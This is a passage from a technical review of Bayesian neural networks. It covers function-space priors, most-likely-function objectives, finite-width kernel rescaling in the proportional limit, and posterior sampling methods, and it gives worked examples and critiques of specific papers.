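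On 11 regression datasets, they ranked six methods for Bayesian networks by the log-likelihood of test data. Their method had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by Sun and colleagues' method at 2.0. Factorised inference over weights came last at 3.5. The small lead over Sun and colleagues suggests that an objective whose ideal value is infinite can still work when one evaluates it only on small sets of inputs.

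A more specific test used 20 measurements of ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, with a prior that encodes the physics of fluid motion. The squared error was 0.021 with this prior and 0.034 for the linearised network with a prior on its weights, so the information about functions did improve the network's predictions. But exact Gaussian process regression had an error of 0.013. When the kernel describes the problem well and the dataset is small, the network adds nothing. The architecture can also conflict with the prior. Small ReLU networks underfitted with smooth priors and lost their uncertainty with rough ones, while tanh networks coped better.

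### Building the function prior into the weights

A third option is to choose a prior over weights whose functions resemble a given Gaussian process. The posterior is then an ordinary weight posterior, and no divergence between random functions is needed. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, start from Mercer's theorem, which writes a kernel as $K(s,t) = \sum_j \lambda_j\phi_j(s)\phi_j(t)$. They define

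$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big\{-\frac12\sum_j \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\Big(\int f_\theta(t)\,\phi_j(t)\,dt\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

The density is low if the function has a large component along some $\phi_j$ where functions drawn from the Gaussian process usually have a small one. Random subsets of the terms and inputs give unbiased estimates of the exponent and its gradient, so a Langevin chain can sample the weights without inverting a kernel matrix. Each step takes time proportional to the number of weights.

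However, the formula uses the density of a Gaussian over functions as a density over weights, without accounting for how much of weight space maps to each function. For example, if a model has one weight, with $f(t) = w^3\phi_1(t)$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the coefficient $w^3$ should have variance 1. Under this prior its variance is $1/3$, because a wide range of weights near zero produces small coefficients.

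Sigmoid units, which Alberts and Bilionis used in their main test, have a more serious problem. Once a unit's bias is very negative, the unit is off over the whole interval, and lowering the bias further barely changes the function. The density then stays above a positive constant over an infinite volume of weights, so it cannot be normalised. The likelihood doesn't fix this, since it too depends only on the function. A finite chain can still produce plausible functions, but they may depend on where it started and how long it ran.

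That test was to imitate Brownian motion. Networks with 1,000 units and 1,000 terms in the sum produced realistic paths. Using 20 terms made the paths far too smooth, even though those 20 account for 99% of the variance. Alberts and Bilionis report a largest covariance error of about 0.43 at $t=1$ and describe it as less than 5%. Brownian motion has variance 1 there, so the two figures are inconsistent.

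They also forecast two years of carbon dioxide measurements from the four years before. A prior built from periodic functions continued the yearly cycle into the forecast, as intended. They compared it with an ordinary Gaussian prior but used a different architecture for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prior's effect. There is still no proof that the functions converge to the chosen Gaussian process.

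Keeping an ordinary Gaussian prior and multiplying it by a penalty on the function solves the normalisation problem. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the prior

$$\tilde p(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\{-\lambda\,R(\theta)\},$$

where $R$ penalises unwanted functions and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If $R$ is never negative, the product has a finite integral because $p(\theta)$ does. Both the prior and the approximation are distributions over the same weights, so their KL divergence can be finite. The resulting prior over functions is a compromise, though, and no longer the Gaussian process that one might have started from.

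### Most likely weights and most likely functions

Ordinary training with weight decay finds the weights with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior. One might prefer the function with the highest posterior density, but those weights generally don't produce it, because a density depends on how one measures volume.

Let a model have a single weight $w \sim \mathcal N(0,1)$ and output $f = e^w$. The most likely weight is 0, which gives $f = 1$. The density of $f$ itself is

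$$p(f) = \frac{1}{f\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\log f)^2/2},$$

and it peaks at $f = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The factor $1/f$ appears because equal steps in $w$ cover less and less of the output scale as $f$ gets smaller. An interval of length 0.2 centred at 0.37 has a probability of 13%, and one centred at 1 has 8%. If we measured intervals on a logarithmic scale, the peak would return to 1. Probabilities and averages don't depend on this choice. The mean of $f$, for example, is 1.65 in either description.

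Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, extended this correction to models with many weights. Their objective is

$$\log p(Y\mid f_\theta(X)) + \log p(\theta) - \frac12\log\det G(\theta), \qquad G(\theta) = \mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\big].$$

The determinant measures how much of function space a small box of weights covers. The average is over inputs from a chosen evaluation distribution, which determines where differences between functions count. In the one-weight example, $G = e^{2w}$, so without data the objective is $-w^2/2 - w$ up to a constant. It is maximized at $w = -1$, where $e^w \approx 0.37$, as before.

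The first test of the objective was a synthetic regression problem where the model and the noise level were correct. The objective gave lower test errors than the most likely weights and fitted the noise less. It also found flatter solutions, since the determinant term favors small derivatives with respect to the weights. But concentrating the evaluation inputs in a small part of the test region increased the error, and assuming ten times the true noise level led to severe underfitting.

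For neural networks, the objective is fundamentally flawed because it can be infinite at functions that fit the targets poorly. In a network with one tanh unit, $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$, changing $w$ has no effect when $v = 0$, so $G$ has determinant zero and the objective is infinite. The "most likely function" is therefore the zero function, whatever the targets are. Qiu and colleagues proved that a similar singularity occurs wherever a symmetry of the network leaves a weight setting unchanged, for instance when two hidden units have identical weights. These points have infinite density but no more probability than other single points, so they cause no trouble for averages over the posterior.

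Adding a constant $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of $G$ removes the singularities, but it also moves the answer back towards the most likely weights. In the exponential example, the best output is 0.37 at $\epsilon = 0$ and 0.71 at $\epsilon = 1$, and it approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ grows. Large networks need a further approximation, because computing the determinant takes too long. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $G$, the correction reduces to a penalty on how much adding small random noise to the weights changes the outputs. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting method L-MAP.

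L-MAP had lower errors than the most likely weights on seven of eight regression datasets. On the concrete dataset, for example, the error was 0.261 instead of 0.272. For an image network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4% and calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. Since L-MAP applies only when $\epsilon$ is large, these results provide little evidence about the uncorrected objective.

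Qiu and colleagues themselves doubt that the most likely function is always the better target. Bayesian predictions use the posterior mean, which can be closer to either the most likely function or the function given by the most likely weights. In the exponential example without data, the mean is 1.65, which is closer to the value given by the most likely weight, 1, than to the most likely function value, 0.37. They also question how much it matters in practice that the most likely weights depend on the parametrisation, since people developed today's architectures and training methods together with the standard parametrisation.

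The function-space alternative of Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, avoids the determinant altogether. It penalises the squared length of the weights together with

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\,f_\theta(A)^\top K_A^{-1} f_\theta(A),$$

where $A$ is a set of context inputs, $K_A$ is a kernel matrix computed from fixed features of a network, and $\tau$ sets the strength. This is the negative log density of a Gaussian over the outputs, used as a factor in a prior over weights. It therefore expresses a preference among functions without identifying the most likely one.

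In the infinite-width limit with Gaussian noise, the posterior at any finite set of inputs is Gaussian, so its most likely values are also its means. The objective of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, needs enough evaluation inputs to determine all the weights, and a wider network needs more of them.

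## Networks whose width is comparable to their dataset

The convergence theorem holds the dataset fixed as the width grows, but a real network with 1,000 units per layer may be trained on 1,000 or 50,000 points. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, also objected to the infinite-width limit because it rules out feature learning and performs considerably worse than the best finite networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

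The proportional limit is a more realistic idealisation, in which the number of training points $n$ and the width $H$ grow together with the ratio $\alpha = n/H$ fixed. In this limit, the NNGP posterior is wrong however wide the network is. But for fully connected networks with one output, most of the correction seems to be a rescaling of the kernel by a single number that depends on the data.

### How the data rescale the kernel

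Linear hidden units give an exact version of this correction. Take one hidden layer with output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{j=1}^H v_j h_j(x),$$

where each $h_j$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $K$ and each $v_j$ is a standard Gaussian. If we fix the readout weights, $f$ is a sum of independent Gaussian processes, so it is itself a Gaussian process, with kernel

$$qK, \qquad q = \frac1H\sum_{j=1}^H v_j^2.$$

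The prior over functions is therefore a Gaussian process with a random scale $q$, which has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/H}$, or 0.045 at width 1,000.

Such a small fluctuation hardly matters when there are few data. Suppose the targets are noiseless, and define

$$s = \frac1n\,Y^\top K^{-1}Y.$$

The value of $s$ is close to 1 if the targets look like a draw from the NNGP prior, and larger if they are bigger or rougher than typical draws. For $s = 4$, raising $q$ from 1 to 1.045 multiplies the likelihood by 1.07 with one training point and by about $e^{64}$ with 1,000. The larger $q$ is only slightly less probable under the prior, so with 1,000 points the posterior shifts toward larger $q$.

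To find that scale, multiply the prior density of $q$ by the density of the targets:

$$p(q\mid D) \propto q^{H/2-1}e^{-Hq/2}\; q^{-n/2}e^{-ns/(2q)}.$$

In the proportional limit, both factors sharpen at the same rate, and $q$ concentrates at the maximum of their product,

$$q = \frac{1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha s}}{2}.$$

| $\alpha = n/H$ | Scale for $s = 0.25$ | Scale for $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
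| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

The first row is the ordinary infinite-width limit. As $\alpha$ grows, $q$ approaches $s$, the value we would get by directly fitting the kernel's scale to the data.

For noiseless targets, multiplying the kernel by $q$ multiplies the predictive variance by $q$ and leaves the predictive mean unchanged, because $q$ cancels in $k_*^\top K^{-1}Y$. With noisy targets, the mean changes too, since a larger kernel makes the noise matter less.

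### Nonlinear hidden units

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, derived the same formula for one hidden layer of nonlinear units whose average output is zero, such as error-function units. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, $q$ minimises what physicists call an effective action,

$$S(q) = q - \log q + \frac{\alpha}{n}\Big[\log\det(\sigma^2 I + qK) + Y^\top(\sigma^2 I + qK)^{-1}Y\Big],$$

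where $K$ is now the NNGP kernel matrix. The terms $q - \log q$ measure how improbable a scale is under the prior, and the bracket measures how poorly a Gaussian process with kernel $qK$ explains the targets.

The main gap in the derivation is its assumption that certain weighted sums of a unit's outputs over the training points are Gaussian. The central limit theorem behind this assumption needs weakly correlated inputs. For error-function or ReLU units and random inputs with $d^0$ coordinates, the theorem guarantees Gaussianity only while $n$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d^0}$. Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic, because direct calculations for linear and quadratic units work when $n$ is proportional to $d^0$. They conjecture that the one-layer formula is exact in the proportional limit.

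They also link it to Student-t processes, but the outputs' characteristic function has the Student-t shape, not their density. The outputs are Gaussian with a gamma-distributed variance, and they would follow a Student-t distribution only if that variance were inverse-gamma.

Pacelli and colleagues tested the formula by Langevin sampling on two binary tasks, telling zeros from ones in MNIST and cars from planes in CIFAR-10. As the formula predicts, test error fell with width when $s$ was above 1 and rose when $s$ was below 1. So a finite network can outperform its infinite-width limit, and one can tell from the training data alone when it will.

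In these experiments, "outperform" refers to the average squared error of single networks drawn from the posterior, which equals the squared error of the predictive mean plus the predictive variance. Without noise, the predictive mean is the same at every width, so averaging the sampled networks' predictions, as in Bayesian prediction, removes the advantage in squared error and leaves only a difference in uncertainty.

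The same caution applies to another of their findings, that a smaller prior variance for the readout weights reduces the error at every width. Once this prior variance is small, reducing it by another factor of 100 lowers the predictive variance by a factor of about 10 and does not change the noiseless mean. The error falls because the sampled networks' predictions vary less, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

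### Exact results for deep linear networks

In *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) proved exact formulas for linear networks with one output and noiseless targets. The formulas hold at every width, depth and dataset size, and involve special functions called Meijer G-functions.

A deep linear network computes $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the product of all its weight matrices. If there are fewer training points than input coordinates, the data fix the part of $\theta$ in the span of the training inputs but not the rest, $\theta_\perp$. Since the prior has no preferred direction, $\theta_\perp$ is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to that span, and the network can learn only its length.

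Without hidden layers, the components of $\theta$ are independent Gaussians, so the data carry no information about the length of its unobserved part. With hidden layers, the components share a random scale, so if the observed part of $\theta$ is large, the unobserved part is probably large too.

In the proportional limit with $L$ hidden layers of equal width and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, one can write Hanin and Zlokapa's result as

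$$q = r^L, \qquad r^L\left(1 + \frac{r-1}{\alpha}\right) = s,$$

so each hidden layer contributes a factor $r$. For $L = 1$ this is the quadratic formula above. If $\alpha = 1$, the solution is $q = s^{L/(L+1)}$. For $s = 4$, the scale is 2 with one hidden layer, 2.83 with three and 3.53 with ten.

If $L$ and $n$ are both large but much smaller than $H$, only the combination

$$\lambda = \frac{Ln}{H}$$

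matters, and $q$ solves $q(1 + \frac{\log q}{\lambda}) = s$. Hanin and Zlokapa call $\lambda$ the effective depth of the posterior. For example, a network of width 10,000 with ten hidden layers and 1,000 training points has $\lambda = 1$. Although it is ten times wider than its dataset, its predictive variance for $s = 4$ is about 2.2 times that of the NNGP. For the infinite-width limit to be accurate, the width must therefore be large compared with depth times dataset size, and being large compared with the dataset is not enough.

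When depth grows in proportion to width, $q$ converges to $s$, the scale with the highest marginal likelihood. A shallow network reaches the same posterior only if one tunes its prior variance to the data. For this reason, Hanin and Zlokapa call the predictions of infinitely deep networks optimal. But the predictive mean at every depth is the prediction of the shortest $\theta$ that fits the data, so depth improves only the estimate of the variance in unobserved directions.

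### Deep nonlinear networks

No comparable theorem covers deep nonlinear networks in the proportional limit, but Baglioni, Keup and colleagues proposed an approximation in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* in May 2026. In a linear network, the empirical kernel of each layer, given the layer below, follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a sum of outer products $gg^\top$ of independent Gaussian vectors. They assume that kernel fluctuations in nonlinear networks behave the same way, and call this assumption the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

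Under this assumption, the prior over functions is a Gaussian process with kernel

$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_L\, K,$$

where $K$ is the NNGP kernel of the deep nonlinear network and each $q_l$ is an independent average of $H$ squared standard Gaussians. For noiseless targets and equal widths, this leads to the same equation for $r$ as before, so in effect the approximation uses the deep linear result with a nonlinear kernel. It also covers ReLU units, because a nonzero average output turns out not to matter in the proportional limit, by an argument that is not fully rigorous.

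Baglioni and colleagues compared the approximation with posterior samples from networks of width 200, with up to about ten hidden layers and up to 500 training points. The approximation usually predicted the training and test errors well, including in cases where the NNGP was far off. For ReLU networks on random Gaussian inputs, the test errors predicted by the NNGP and the approximation crossed at a depth of about three layers, and the sampled networks followed the approximation on both sides of the crossing. A first-order correction to the NNGP has the same sign at every depth, so it could not produce such a crossing.

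The errors grew when depth and $\alpha$ were both large. With error-function units on random Gaussian inputs at $\alpha = 2.5$, the predicted test error was at most 5–8% off. At the same $\alpha$, ReLU networks began to deviate from the approximation beyond three layers.

In convolutional networks, the single scale by which the data adjust the kernel becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of image patches. The posterior can therefore give different weights to different patches and to correlations between them. The infinite-width limit ignores correlations between different patches in this architecture. On MNIST with 500 training images, the matrix version closely matched sampled networks with one convolutional layer.

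### What the hidden layer learns

A single scale factor seems too simple to count as feature learning. But $qK$ is the kernel that gives the right predictions after averaging over the readout weights, and the kernel of the hidden units themselves can look quite different. For one layer of linear units and noiseless targets, the average empirical kernel under the posterior, for a given $q$, is

$$\left(1-\frac1H\right)K + \frac{1}{qH}\,YY^\top.$$

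The second term means that one direction in the hidden layer copies the targets. If $n = H = 1{,}000$, $q = 1$ and the targets are $\pm1$, this term changes each entry of the kernel by only 0.001. But the changes are all aligned with the targets, so the term has an eigenvalue of 1, which does not shrink as width and dataset size grow in proportion.

Mean-field scaling makes the change much larger, because for noiseless targets it amounts to multiplying the targets by $\sqrt H$. In the example with $s = 1$, the entries change by 0.03 instead of 0.001, and the predictive variance falls to about $1/32$ of its value under the usual scaling.

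Baglioni and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with four hidden ReLU layers, trained to tell cars from planes with 1,000 images. Under mean-field scaling with a suitably strengthened likelihood, the last layer's kernel developed a clear block for each class. The rescaled NNGP kernel has no such blocks, but it still predicted the test error well. Mean-field networks had a lower error than networks with the usual scaling, mostly because their predictive variance was smaller. Their mean predictions were about as accurate, so visible features in the hidden layer are weak evidence that the mean predictions have improved.

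In the proportional limit, a hidden layer of width $H$ in a fully connected network has about $H^2$ incoming weights, but there are only about $H$ training targets. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that more complex learning may begin when the dataset grows like $H^2$.

### Nearly linear layers

In *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, Hanin and Jiang (2026) give rigorous results for a different kind of deep network. They replace the nonlinearity $\phi(u)$ with $c\,\phi(u/c)$, where $c$ grows with the network, and use a similar construction for leaky ReLU. Each layer is then almost linear, but many layers together have a noticeable nonlinear effect. Without this "shaping", the outputs of very deep networks degenerate.

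The kernel now changes by a small random amount at each layer. Hanin and Jiang proved that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions converge to those given by a stochastic differential equation for the kernel as depth and width grow in proportion. They enlarge the dataset only after taking this limit, holding $\lambda = Ln/H$ fixed. They expect the order of the limits not to matter, but have not proved it.

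Their equation is hard to solve in general, so the main findings are first-order expansions for small $\lambda$. For noiseless targets, the predictive variance is multiplied by approximately

$$1 + \lambda(s-1),$$

where $s$ uses the inner-product kernel of the inputs. This agrees with the deep linear result to first order. The predictive mean stays at that of the infinite-width kernel.

In shaped ReLU networks, unlike in linear networks, depth can lower the marginal likelihood. For example, with perpendicular inputs of equal length, noiseless targets and a prior output variance of 1, adding layers makes the data less likely if the targets are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers, but more likely if they are all $+1$. This happens because ReLU layers increase the correlation between perpendicular inputs, which helps when their targets agree.

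### Fixed width and unlimited data

The opposite order of limits keeps the network fixed and lets the dataset grow. In an ordinary statistical model, the posterior then approaches a narrow Gaussian around the true parameters. This can fail for neural networks because many weight settings compute the same function. Consider $f(x) = vwx$, with standard Gaussian priors on $v$ and $w$, and $n$ observations of the target 0 at $x = 1$ with noise variance 1. The likelihood is proportional to $e^{-nv^2w^2/2}$, so the posterior concentrates on the whole cross formed by the lines $v = 0$ and $w = 0$. No Gaussian approximates this shape, even though the function converges to zero. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes such posteriors using algebraic geometry. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the average likelihood, relative to a perfect fit, shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$. Watanabe replaced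 $d/2$ with a learning coefficient, which is often smaller and depends on the geometry of the weight settings that compute the true function. Here the coefficient is $1/2$ instead of 1, and the average likelihood shrinks like $n^{-1/2}\log n$. After a million observations, it is about 0.006, compared with 0.000001 for a model with two separately identified parameters.

### Sampling finite networks

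Testing any of these theories requires reliable samples from the posterior of a finite network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a random momentum, simulates their motion for many steps using the gradient of the log posterior density, and accepts or rejects the end point. It can travel much further between samples than a random walk. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied this method to modern networks, with several chains spread over hundreds of Google's TPU chips. It computed every gradient on the full training set, because noise from random subsets changes the distribution being sampled.

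Whether such chains agree depends on whether one compares their weights or their outputs. Suppose two chains settle on copies of the same peak that differ by the sign of a tanh unit. If a weight of this unit averages $+1$ in one chain and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each, the $\hat R$ diagnostic for this weight is about 14, where the ideal is 1. Yet the two chains make identical predictions, so $\hat R$ for the outputs is 1. A high $\hat R$ for the weights can therefore be harmless, and a value near 1 can be misleading because individual weights in a wide network barely move from the prior.

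More recent evidence comes from Baglioni and colleagues, who ran chains of about ten million samples for networks with up to roughly a million weights. Independent chains gave consistent results, even for the distribution of the output at individual test points. Baglioni and colleagues think networks with 10,000 units per layer and 10,000 training points are within reach.

But they also found chains that looked converged and were not. With six or more hidden ReLU layers, $\alpha = 2.5$ and little noise, the training and test errors stayed level for up to millions of steps, then dropped sharply and never returned to their earlier values. Two other versions of Langevin sampling, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and pCN all gave results consistent with plain Langevin, and these samplers are unlikely to all share the same fault. The drop became more pronounced when width and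 dataset grew together, so it is probably not a small-network effect.

The errors matched the Wishart approximation before the drop and were lower afterwards, so the approximation seems to describe a long-lived temporary state in these networks. Nobody has explained the transition yet. Because of it, agreement between a short chain and the theory is not enough to confirm either.

### When sampling weights amounts to sampling functions

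In 2022, Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed in *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics* that, for several models, a sampler that works with functions is the same as one that works with weights. One might have expected the function sampler to be much faster, since symmetries create so many copies of each peak.

A linear model shows why. Let $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_i \omega_i$, with standard Gaussian priors, one target $y$ and noise variance 1. In continuous time, Langevin sampling moves each weight according to

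$$d\omega_i = \left(\frac{y-f}{\sqrt H} - \omega_i\right)dt + \sqrt2\,dB_i,$$

where the $B_i$ are independent Brownian motions. Adding up the equations and dividing by $\sqrt H$ gives

$$df = (y-2f)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB.$$

This is exactly Langevin sampling of the output. The number of weights doesn't affect how quickly the output becomes independent of its starting point. The weights also move in other directions, but those movements have no effect on $f$.

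For nonlinear models, Wang and colleagues proved a similar equivalence when each function comes from only one weight setting. The sampler over functions then takes steps whose size and direction depend on how the weights map to functions. They extended this to a simplified network,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^d \sin(\theta_i x),$$

with positive weights and some technical conditions. Permuting the weights leaves $f$ unchanged, so weight space splits into $d!$ equivalent regions, one for each ordering of the weights. When a chain crosses into a neighbouring region, the function changes just as if the chain had bounced off the boundary and stayed where it was. The chain doesn't need to visit all $d!$ regions, because one region already contains every function.

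For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from small simulations. Wang and colleagues sampled networks with widths from 20 to 500 on a one-input regression problem, scaling the step size so that the outputs moved by similar amounts at every width. With seven training points, the predictive intervals converged at a similar rate in narrow and wide networks. With three training points, so did an estimated distance from the true function posterior.

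The equivalence removes redundant weights as a reason for slow sampling, but sampling functions can also be slow. Precise data still make the posterior narrow in some directions, the problem that repriorisation addresses. The sudden drops that Baglioni and colleagues observed also appeared in the outputs, so weight symmetries cannot fully explain them.

The equivalence also fails for some methods that work with weights. Wang and colleagues give an example in which only the fractional part of each weight affects the function, so weights of 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 all define the same function. Langevin sampling converges quickly to the function posterior in this example. Particle-based variational inference instead moves a set of weight settings towards high posterior density and uses a repulsive force to keep them apart. The settings can end up very far apart while all defining the single most likely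 function. The repulsion between them is then negligible, and the estimated uncertainty is close to zero.
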